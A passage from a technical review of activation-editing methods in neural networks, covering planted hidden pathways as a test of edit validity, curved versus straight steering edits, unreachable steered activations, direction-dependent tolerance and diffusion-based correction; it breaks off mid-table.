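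Better transfer is a practical reason to keep edits close to natural activations, but it is only indirect evidence about mechanisms. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance between edited and natural activations does not rule out hidden pathways.

### Whether distance identifies the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that", and the other was subject-verb agreement. Each planted unit measures an activation along one direction and responds only above a threshold. They set the threshold above the highest value on any of their test prompts, so the units stay inactive until an edit triggers them.

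They could then switch the planted pathways off and repeat any edit. If a successful edit stopped working, it had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They compared this label with several measures of distance at the edited layer using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen success without that label. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

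On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful edits. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task.

The mix of edits may explain part of this. Some edits added mean-difference vectors at up to five times their natural length, which can move an activation far away while the network still uses its normal mechanism. Others used DAS but excluded the directions in which natural activations vary most, so these patches were probably short. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to movement in directions of low variation, did better on the gender task in GPT-2 and usually in the Pythia models. It was still below chance in Qwen, so the mix of edits is at best an incomplete explanation.

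Liu and Chen propose a test of the later layers instead. They record the range of each later MLP unit in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edit, force every unit to stay within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. In case 1 of the four-number network, this would force u₃ from 0.5 to 0 and remove the prediction of A, while in case 2 it would change nothing.

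They planted several kinds of pathway. A "silent" pathway adds new units, and a "distributed" one spreads its effect over 64 existing units. An "in-range" pathway uses 128 existing units but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural. Their test has a variant for such cases, which first moves the later activations to a surface fitted to nearby natural activations. The table gives the AUROC for some of the models and pathways.

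| Model and task | Pathway | Nearest neighbour | Local PCA | Null-space test | Limiting each unit | Projecting, then limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | Silent | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | Silent | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | Distributed | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2, gender | In-range | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
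| Pythia-1.4B, gender | In-range | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | In-range | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Grant and colleagues' null-space test did better than distance on the silent and distributed pathways, probably because it checks whether the departure affects the output. It did worse than chance on the in-range pathways in the table. The high scores for limiting each unit are less impressive for silent pathways, because limiting nearly repeats the operation that defined the label. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check and regard the in-range case as unsolved.

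Searches that reward the intended output also found the planted pathways. On the gender task, when researchers trained DAS with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced this share from nearly all successes to under 5%.

These figures show what can happen when a hidden pathway is available, not how often ordinary models contain one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on later units leaving their natural ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on the agreement task for one kind of edit, a DAS search at the final token that excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. This check could miss a pathway that stays within natural ranges, so even the low figures don't prove that the edits used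 the normal mechanism.

Some experimenters use a control position instead. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports patches at two neighbouring tokens in the language model *Gemma 3*. The patches changed the activations by similar amounts, with cosine similarities of 0.999 to the unedited activations. At layer 25, patching the first token restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the second restored −1.4%. General damage from the size of the change is therefore unlikely to explain the effect at the first token. A hidden pathway still could, because it might respond to a change at one token and not at the next.

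Researchers could apply Liu and Chen's test to Othello-GPT without planting anything. They would record the range of each later unit's activations in real games where the target square has the intended colour, then edit the board and force the units to stay within those ranges. If the network still predicted the legal moves for the edited board, units working outside their normal ranges could not be responsible for the predictions.

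## Following the curve of natural activations instead of a straight line

Natural activations for different values of a property may lie along a curve. If they do, a straight edit from one natural activation to another leaves the curve in between. Two studies from 2026 compared straight edits with edits that follow the curve. Their results affect what we can conclude when a straight edit fails or produces strange outputs.

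### A straight line across a circle

Suppose the natural activations form a circle of radius r, and an edit moves an activation along the chord between two points an angle θ apart. The midpoint of the chord is r cos(θ/2) from the centre, so it lies inside the circle by

r(1 − cos(θ/2))

For a right angle, this is 0.29r. The table also gives the ratio of arc length to chord length. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, the angle would be 51 degrees between neighbouring days and 154 degrees between days three apart.

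| Angle between the points | Midpoint lies inside by | Curved distance / straight distance |
|---|---|---|
| 51° | 0.10r | 1.03 |
| 90° | 0.29r | 1.11 |
| 154° | 0.78r | 1.38 |
| 180° | r | 1.57 |

For small angles the departure is about rθ²/8, so halving an edit's length cuts its departure to a quarter. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent personas, proposes the ratio in the last column as a guide to when following the curve will help. Where the ratio is close to 1, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide. In a *Curveball Steering* (2026) test on artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature, straight edits became drastically worse only beyond a curvature of about 8, on a scale from 0.1 to 20.

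Projecting onto the convex hull, as Grant and colleagues proposed, would not correct the midpoint, because the convex hull of a circle is the whole disc, which already contains the midpoint.

An added vector has a further problem, because it is the same for every starting point. The vector (−r, r) moves an activation from (r, 0) to (0, r), a quarter of the way around the circle. Adding it again gives (−r, 2r), which is 2.24r from the centre. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), on image generators, gives a formula for an edit that depends on the starting point:

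x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here z is the activation's position along the curve, γ(z) is the point on the curve at that position, and α is how far to move. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the formula reduces to x′ = x + αw, which is ordinary vector addition.

Each point on the straight or curved path is a separate edit in a separate run, and both paths end at the same activation. Curvature therefore matters when an edit stops partway, goes too far, or reuses a vector from a different starting point. It cannot explain why an edit fails if that edit lands exactly on a natural activation for the target value.

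### Inferring a distribution from a list of numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a property that varies continuously. The researchers gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a single token for each of these numbers, so its probabilities for the next number at each comma form a distribution that researchers can compare with the true one. After about 100 numbers, the two match closely.

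The researchers collected activations at the commas for nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with σ fixed at 100. They averaged the activations for each mean to get its centroid. The centroids lie along a clearly curved path, so they fitted a spline, a smooth curve through the centroids. Activations from other families of language models had similar shapes.

They then tried to turn activations for a mean of 300 into activations for a mean of 500, keeping σ at 100. The straight edit adds half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300:

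x′ = x + 0.5(c₇₀₀ − c₃₀₀)

The curved edit follows the spline instead. When the straight edits had raised the output's mean to 500, the output's spread was much larger than the target's standard deviation of 100. The curved edits kept the outputs considerably closer to the target. Sarfati and colleagues show this in plots and text but don't give a numerical distance from the target.

It is not obvious why the straight edit should widen the distribution. The researchers describe the edited activations as coming from the last layer, after which the model only rescales them and applies one linear operation to get a score for each number. For a normal distribution, the score of a number n is −(n − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the scores for a mean of 500 with the same σ, because

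½[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] = (n − 500)² + 200²

and the extra constant does not affect the probabilities. Apart from the rescaling, a straight edit would therefore have been correct if the model's scores were those of perfect normal distributions.

One possible cause of the straight edit's failure is that the model scores improbable numbers too high. With a mean of 300, the score at 700 should be 8 below its peak. Suppose it is only 4 below, and that with a mean of 700, the score at 300 is also only 4 below its peak. The averaged score is then −2 at 300, 500 and 700, so the edited distribution is far too wide.

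In another of their experiments, the input switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its output distribution became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model therefore produces wide distributions without being edited when the evidence changes. The straight edit may have reached activations like these, which are natural but represent the wrong state. Comparing the edited activations with those recorded after a switch would test this.

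### An accurate probe that gives a poor edit

Sarfati and colleagues also edited activations along directions from a linear probe, which they trained to tell the nine means apart. The probe's accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. They added a multiple of the difference between the probe's vectors for 700 and 300, and the outputs again moved far from the family of distributions with σ = 100.

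The probe is accurate because flat boundaries can separate the means even though the activations lie on a curve. Its training only requires it to separate the means, so the line between two of its vectors need not follow the natural activations. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, which suggests that the direction that best separates nearby means changes along the curve.

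The researchers then fitted a smooth curve through the probe's vectors and used a different direction at each point. This kept the standard deviation close to its original value while the mean rose, but only between about 300 and 500. Following the probe's geometry evidently doesn't fully replace following the activations.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and reported numerical results in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They edited the residual stream at the last token after layer 28, near the end of the network.

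The activation manifold is a spline through the average activation for each correct answer, computed in the 64 dimensions in which the activations varied most. The spline is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

They built a second curve, which they call the behaviour manifold, from the model's outputs. Each output is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one for everything else. They averaged the outputs for each correct answer, took square roots of the probabilities, and fitted another spline. The square roots make ordinary distance proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

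Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the activation curve closely match distances along the behaviour curve. The first two columns of the table show how well distances along the behaviour curve correlate with distances between the same activations, measured along the activation curve and in a straight line. The last two columns give their naturalness scores for edits along curved and straight paths, where lower is better.

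| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Score, curved path | Score, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations for letters and ages are less striking than they look, because the researchers supplied the order in which both curves pass through the answers. The distance along either curve between two ages is the sum of the steps between them, so it grows with the number of steps. If the steps are roughly even, the two distances will correlate strongly whatever shape the curves have. A useful control would be to put the ages in the same arbitrary order on both curves, which might still give a high correlation.

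The naturalness score comes from the edits. For each pair of answers, the researchers edited the activation to 50 points along the path and measured how far each output distribution p was from the nearest point q on the behaviour curve:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The score adds up a logarithm over the 50 points. The quantity inside the logarithm is the overlap between two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. Dividing each score by 50 and reversing the logarithm gives a typical overlap. For ages, this is 0.90 on the curved path and 0.76 on the straight path, a substantial difference. For weekdays, it is 0.993 on the curved path and 0.982 on the straight path, so both stay close to natural outputs on average, although the straight path is worse near its middle.

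Along the curve, the most probable answer moves through neighbouring days, whereas on the straight path probability jumps between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes become more probable than any single day.

### The two edits replaced different parts of the activation

The comparison has a confound, which Wurgaft and colleagues describe in their appendix. The curved edit changed only the 64 dimensions that contain the curve and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. The straight edit replaced all 4,096 dimensions with a weighted average of two centroids, which deleted anything specific to the prompt. The difference in scores could therefore come from the shape of the path or from what each edit replaced.

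*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four tasks on a version of the model trained to follow instructions and confined both edits to 64 dimensions. The scores below use the same distance but a different scale, so they aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Task | Straight path | Spline | Target becomes most probable at the end, both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
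| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 28.6% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 42.0% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 100% |

The curve's advantage almost disappears, and the straight path scores slightly better for months and ages. But these edits hardly steered the model in some tasks. In the weekday task, a weekday was the most probable token at fewer than 5% of the points on either path. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the dimensions outside the 64, which still hold values from the original prompt.

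Months and ages are more informative because the target always became the most probable token there, though its average probability was only about 13% or 14%. The follow-up therefore makes it uncertain how much of the 2.8-fold average improvement comes from following the curve, but it does not refute the original result. A better comparison would replace the same dimensions in both edits and first check that the shared endpoint reliably produces the target.

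### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also have evidence that is less exposed to this confound. They chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began on a straight line and was scored only on how well the outputs matched, yet the paths it found bent towards the activation curve. On an R² measure where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve, these paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 respectively.

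Makelov and colleagues found that a search rewarded for its effect on the output can settle on a direction that real inputs never use. Here a similar search moved towards natural activations, which is good evidence that position along the curve matters to the output. But the researchers helped the search by letting it change only the 32 dimensions in which activations varied most. In every task except weekdays, they also penalised activations of unusual length to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin", so unnatural solutions were evidently available.

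### A car on a hill

The researchers repeated the comparison in a network with a more literal world representation. In the simulated task Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The network predicts the next video frame from the current frame and an action. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, and they fitted a spline to these activations according to the car's position.

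The curve folds back so far that the two ends of the track have similar activations. Moving the activations along the curve gave predicted frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they were moved in a straight line instead, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. A linear probe still recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, so high probe accuracy does not imply that straight edits are safe.

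The frames are better evidence here than the numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.996 between distances along the activation and behaviour curves, but they calculated the "behaviour" from how close each encoder activation is to the average activation for each position. This "behaviour" is therefore a function of the same activations they compare it with, not of the frames the network predicts.

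### What a failed straight edit shows

A network can depend entirely on a curved representation and still give odd outputs after a straight edit. Suppose the weekdays lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Later layers score each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction, and an unrelated token always scores 0.5. On a natural activation for a day, that day scores 1, well above every alternative.

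The table follows a straight path from Monday to Thursday, using only the circle and these scores.

| Point on the straight path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | Monday |
| One quarter | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.43 | Monday |
| Halfway | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Unrelated token |
| Three quarters | −0.43 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.52 | Thursday |
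| End | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | Thursday |

Along the straight path, the answer jumps from Monday to an unrelated word and then to Thursday, much as Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Halfway along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.90, well above the unrelated word. An experimenter who tried only the straight path might conclude that the network does not use the circle, even though the network in this example chooses a day using only the circle.

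A failed straight-line edit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the representation, because the edit may have followed the wrong path. An edit that produces incoherent text is also weak evidence of this. It shows that the network handles the edited activation badly, but the network may still rely on the representation when the activation lies on the curve.

Researchers shouldn't attribute every failed edit to curvature. They can measure the ratio of curved to straight distance before editing, and if it is close to 1, curvature is unlikely to be the reason for a failure. They can also edit directly to the target's centroid. If that has no effect, as in most of Oozeer and colleagues' weekday edits, no choice of path will help. The edit may instead have left other copies of the information in place.

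A straight edit can also fail because the probe found a poor direction. This probably happened in the maze-solving networks, where edits along single autoencoder features could add a connection even though they were also straight.

A successful curved edit shows that behaviour depends on where the activation lies along the curve. The edited activations stay close to natural ones, so a hidden pathway is a less likely explanation than it is for a long straight edit. But, as usual with more natural edits, the curved edit identifies what affects behaviour less precisely, because everything that varies along the curve changes together.

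### What it takes to fit a curve

Fitting a spline requires natural examples with known labels. Researchers also have to know the order of the values, or find it from the activations, and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. They can do this for days of the week or people's ages, but it is much less clear how to do it for a property such as a model's tendency to flatter users.

Oozeer and colleagues use the model's outputs to learn a distance measure, which requires a list of possible answers but no labels for individual prompts. Their edits replaced the whole activation and moved the model towards the target more strongly than the spline did. The outputs along the way were more natural than the spline's for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. For ages, they scored 0.53 and the spline's scored 0.21, where lower is more natural. A diffusion model that corrects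 edited activations also learns from unlabelled examples.

Even with labels, a centroid also reflects other features that tend to vary with the value. In the weekday questions, each answer occurs equally often with every starting day, so the starting day averages out. In the age questions, the answer is always one to ten years above the starting age, so moving along the curve from 30 to 60 also moves towards activations from questions with a much higher starting age. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the later layers use the starting age or the answer.

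Separating two properties requires a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one for a task in which the model learns a 5 × 5 grid of words from a random walk through it. Moving along one dimension of the surface changed either the row or the column, with little effect on the other. This worked because they had natural activations for all 25 positions.

The effect of changing one property can depend on the value of another, so fitting a separate curve for each property and adding the results to save data may not work. Sarfati and colleagues tried this with the mean and standard deviation (σ) of their number lists, adding the changes from one curve fitted for the mean at σ = 100 and another fitted for σ at a mean of 500. The predicted centroids did not match the real ones.

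### Why a board has no single curve

An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which gives 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, combinations. Legal play can't reach most of them, but too many remain to collect natural activations for each one. The squares also vary nearly independently, so the boards have no single order. A curve through them would have to change many squares at once, but the edit is meant to change only one.

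A straight edit may be the right choice for Othello-GPT. If each square adds its own vector to the activation, independent of the other squares, then switching a disc from "yours" to "mine" always means adding the same difference. The result is natural whenever real games produce the new board. There are also no intermediate values between "yours" and "mine" for the path to pass through. Adding the same vector works across many games, which suggests that Othello-GPT's encoding is at least close to additive.

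Sarfati and colleagues' test of adding two curves could be applied to the 2,016 pairs of board squares. Researchers could measure the average change in activation when one square differs, do the same for a second square, and check how closely the sum predicts the change when both differ. The sum would be most likely to fail for neighbouring squares, since moves often flip them together. Where it fails, the direction for one square depends on the state of another, and a fixed added vector will be wrong in some positions.

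Continuous properties of a game, such as player skill, are better candidates for a curve. Karvonen's best edits for chess skill added roughly half of the difference between the activations for weak and strong players. If activations for intermediate players lie on a curve, a straight edit strays furthest from it about halfway along the line. Karvonen compared only the two ends of the scale. Lichess records a rating for every player, so researchers could compute a centroid for each band of ratings and check whether the centroids lie on a curve.

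## Added vectors in large language models: unreachable states and a learned correction

Adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations almost always creates a state that no prompt could have produced. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this under assumptions that fit many current models. This is true even of displacements too small to matter, so researchers judging an edit also need to know how much displacement the model tolerates. That amount depends heavily on the direction.

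### Why an edit misses every natural activation

A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many natural activations at each layer. If prompt length were unlimited, there would still be only countably many, which is enough for the proof.

For a random vector, the argument is short. Take a natural activation r and draw v from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. The edit lands on another natural activation r′ only if v is exactly r′ − r, and any single vector has probability zero. Adding up over all natural activations gives

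P(r + v is natural) ≤ Σ P(v = r′ − r) = 0

In practice, v is usually a mean-difference vector, which depends on the same weights Θ as r and r′, so this argument no longer works. Mishra and colleagues instead treat the weights as random and consider

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − r(Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the edited activation coincides with r′. If the model's components are smooth enough, as tanh and GELU are, g equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which g is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for each pair of prompts.

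The argument for trained models builds on work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that gradient descent preserves this property. The smoothness assumption excludes networks with ReLU units because the ReLU function has a corner at zero.

The theorem also requires at least two prompts in each of the two groups used to compute the mean difference v. With only one prompt in each, v would be the exact difference between two natural activations, and adding it to one would give the other. But even a vector chosen to produce a natural activation at one position almost surely won't produce one at the next, so the whole sequence of edited activations still matches no prompt.

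Computers store numbers with limited precision, so exact coincidences are possible in principle. The theorem does not cover this case, but Mishra and colleagues got similar experimental results after rounding a model's numbers to four bits.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that affects whether a model declines a request and another that changes its persona, with ten prompts for each.

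Their search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one produces a matching activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered every prompt from its unedited activations, but with edited activations it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model.

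That failure was almost inevitable, because the first position has only one natural activation for each token in the vocabulary, and nearly any displacement will miss them all. The more informative result is that the nearest token was usually the original one, even when the vector was strong. The edits had moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them close to another. However, SipIt considers only prompts of the same length, and at each position it compares only continuations of the text it has already reconstructed, so a prompt with entirely different wording might come closer.

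The researchers tested longer prompts by inserting up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the original request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often behaved much as it did with the vector, but its activations were further from the edited ones than they were with no examples.

This result also shows a limit of the theorem, which is about activations rather than text. Two different activations can lead to the same output, so the theorem does not establish the claim in one of the paper's captions that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour.

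### Tiny edits are unreachable too

The theorem applies to steering vectors of any nonzero length, so even a vector a millionth as long would almost surely produce unreachable activations. The curved edits in the previous section pass through averages of natural activations, which generally match no prompt either.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the natural activations (t, t) come from a finite number of games. An edit from (−1, −1) to (0.999, 0.999) may match none of them, but later layers would process the result much like a real black piece. The edit to (1, −1) also matches none of them, so reachability does not distinguish the two edits, even though the second can activate the silent unit.

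A more useful question is whether any prompt produces an activation within some distance ε of the edited one. Mishra and colleagues leave this for future work. The largest safe ε depends on the later layers, because a mismatch is harmless if those layers respond the same way to every activation within that distance.

### Flat regions and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this tolerance by moving between the activations of two prompts. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other ended in "in" instead of "very". They took the activations A and B at the last position after the first layer, then replaced A with

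A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original value.

With these two prompts, the final activation hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. The researchers call the parts with little change stable regions. When the prompts were nearly equivalent, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was gradual, which they take to mean that both activations lay in the same region.

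They repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models. In untrained models the change was close to linear, and it became sharper with training, so the tolerance must develop during training. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Nearly all the activations along these paths are unreachable in Mishra and colleagues' sense, but within a flat region the model behaves almost as it does on a natural activation. Many units can also change without much effect on the output. On paths that seemed to cross only one boundary, hundreds or thousands of the gates that control MLP units in the last layer changed sign. Grant and colleagues suggest auditing which units are active after an edit, but this is a problem because many of the changes may be unimportant.

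Stable regions also make it harder to interpret an edit that has no effect. If the edit stops before the region's boundary, the prediction will stay the same even if the network uses the property. Karvonen's chess networks, for example, still moved the missing piece when the scale of the edit was too small. Testing a range of scales helps avoid wrongly concluding that the network doesn't use the property.

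These paths run between two natural activations, whereas an added vector can move an activation well beyond both. The experiments also edited the first layer, which leaves many later layers to dampen the change. Edits after the seventh layer gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. Wurgaft and colleagues edited near the end of their network, which may partly explain why their straight paths produced strange outputs along the way.

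### Tolerance depends on direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared edits in different directions while keeping the activation's length constant. They rotated each activation x towards a direction d by an angle θ:

x′ = cos(θ) x + sin(θ) ‖x‖ d

where d has length 1 and is at right angles to x. They made the edit after an early layer, measured the change in the second-to-last layer, and recorded the angle at which this change passed a threshold.

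By one measure of the change in the model's output, the strongest direction tested had about 70 times the effect of the weakest. Two edits of equal length can therefore disturb a model by very different amounts, which is another weakness of using a random vector of the same length as a control.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also used a better control, the average of 30 differences between the activations of randomly paired prompts. This direction reflects how natural activations vary, but the pairs have no conceptual difference in common. Researchers could use the same control for the chess edits by averaging the differences between random pairs of positions.

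Their main result concerns mixtures of two directions. If only the size of an edit matters, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, a mixture should pass the threshold at the same size as either direction alone. They describe the response with an exponent p, which is 2 in this case and higher if mixtures have less effect. For an equal mixture of two directions to which the model is equally sensitive, the required size relative to either direction alone, measured by sin(θ), is

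2^(1/2 − 1/p)

In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions that represent concepts such as wealth or gender, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for the three kinds of control direction. At 2.42, a mixture has to be only about 6% larger, but p was also above 2 for concept directions in five other models.

The researchers interpret this as error correction that suppresses interference between features but preserves the features. They acknowledge that later layers may instead be moving slightly unnatural activations back towards the manifold. If so, models already correct small departures, and only larger ones affect the output.

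*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports more direct evidence of such a recovery. After researchers added a vector, the difference between the edited and unedited activations along that vector shrank exponentially over the following layers, and the two activations pointed in increasingly similar directions. However, those layers may already have used the vector to produce changes in other directions before it faded, so an activation can look almost recovered while the edit still affects the output.

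### A small part of the vector with a large effect

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that a small component of an added vector can cause much of the change in a model's output. They defined a loss L(v) that is low when the vector v makes the model likely to begin its output with a word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then estimated the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

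They call the 15 directions with the strongest curvature sharp, and remove the vector's components along them:

v_clean = v − Σ (v·eᵢ)eᵢ

Here each eᵢ is a sharp direction of length 1. If the components along these directions make up a share q of the vector's squared length, the cosine similarity between the original and cleaned vectors is √(1 − q). In most cases q was between 1% and 5%, so cleaning hardly changed the vector's direction or length.

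In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, q was 2.6%, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.987. The original vector changed the next-token probabilities by about 19 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Cleaning the vector reduced this change to between a quarter and a third of its original size.

The cleaned vectors scored better than the originals in all 25 text-generation comparisons, so weaker steering alone does not explain the smaller change. On one sentiment test with Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

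We can limit how much the cleaning could have changed the distance from natural activations, although Azizi and colleagues did not measure that distance. The removed part has √0.026, or 16%, of the original vector's length. The two edited activations are therefore separated by 16% of the edit's length, so their distances from the nearest natural activation differ by at most that much. Their effects on the output differed three- to fourfold.

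Natural activations may vary little along the sharp directions. The 15 directions with the most natural variation overlapped with the sharp ones about as little as two random sets would. But natural activations must vary somewhat along the sharp directions, because the steering vectors are differences between averages of natural activations. In Llama, a random vector would have about 0.4% of its squared length in 15 of the 4,096 dimensions, while the steering vectors typically had 1–5% of theirs in the sharp directions. A long vector might push an activation beyond its natural range along these directions, but researchers would need to measure this directly.

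Azizi and colleagues also argue that the sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. Vectors made only from the sharp component made the model favour the opposite response for 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. But random vectors did the same for 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, so some of these reversals may be due to general disruption.

Added vectors can be unreliable for other reasons too. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour. Researchers make each vector by averaging individual differences between activations, and the vectors worked more reliably when those differences pointed in similar directions. When they don't, a fixed vector may be wrong for many inputs even if the edited activations look natural.

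Researchers could use the cleaning step to check probe-guided edits. If the added vector lies along a linear probe's weights, removing 2.6% of its squared length would preserve 97.4% of the change in the probe's score. If the model's predictions then no longer changed as intended, the removed sharp component must have been necessary for the effect.

This would not show that the original effect was damage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models are especially sensitive to directions that represent concepts, so the sharp component might be the part the network normally uses. Researchers could test this in a board-game model by adding the sharp component alone and checking whether it produces the correct moves for the edited board or disrupts predictions more generally.

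### Learning what natural activations look like

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* instead trains a second network to correct edited activations. This network, called the Generative Latent Prior, is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from examples. Diffusion models are best known for generating images, but this one learns from activations.

The training data are one billion residual-stream activations from a middle layer, which the language model produced while processing web text. During training, the researchers mix each activation z₀ with random noise n:

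z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tn

where t is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model receives z_t and t and learns to predict n − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. By starting from pure noise and taking small steps in the opposite direction, it can generate new activations.

To correct an edit, the researchers start from the edited activation instead of pure noise:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
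2. Standardise each coordinate, using its average and standard deviation on natural activations.
3. Mix the result half and half with random noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps.
5. Return the coordinates to their original scale and continue running the language model.

More noise gives the diffusion model more freedom to correct the activation, but preserves less of the edit.

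The researchers tested the diffusion model by generating 50,000 activations from pure noise and comparing them with real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets. The table also gives the distance between real activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and the distance between two samples of real activations, which serves as a floor.

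| Activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Generated by the largest diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |

For Llama 1B, the generated activations come close to the floor. The improvement over the autoencoder's reconstructions is smaller for Llama 8B, where the generated activations are 3.33 above the floor and the reconstructions are 4.31 above it. The autoencoder has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from real activations.

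These distances do not measure how natural a corrected edit is, because the researchers computed them on activations generated from pure noise. The Fréchet distance also compares only averages and covariances, so it can miss the shape of the manifold. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have the same average and covariance as a suitably sized Gaussian cloud, so the distance between the two sets is zero even though almost none of the cloud lies on the circle.

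### What the correction does to an edit

A simple case shows which parts of an edit the correction would preserve. Suppose that, after standardising, natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution along some direction, with average 0 and standard deviation s, independently of all other directions. With t = 0.5 and a perfect diffusion model, an edited coordinate y becomes

y′ = s(y + n)/√(1 + s²)

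where n is random noise with standard deviation 1. The noise averages out to zero, so on average a share s/√(1 + s²) of the edited coordinate remains.

| Natural standard deviation, s | Share of the coordinate that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
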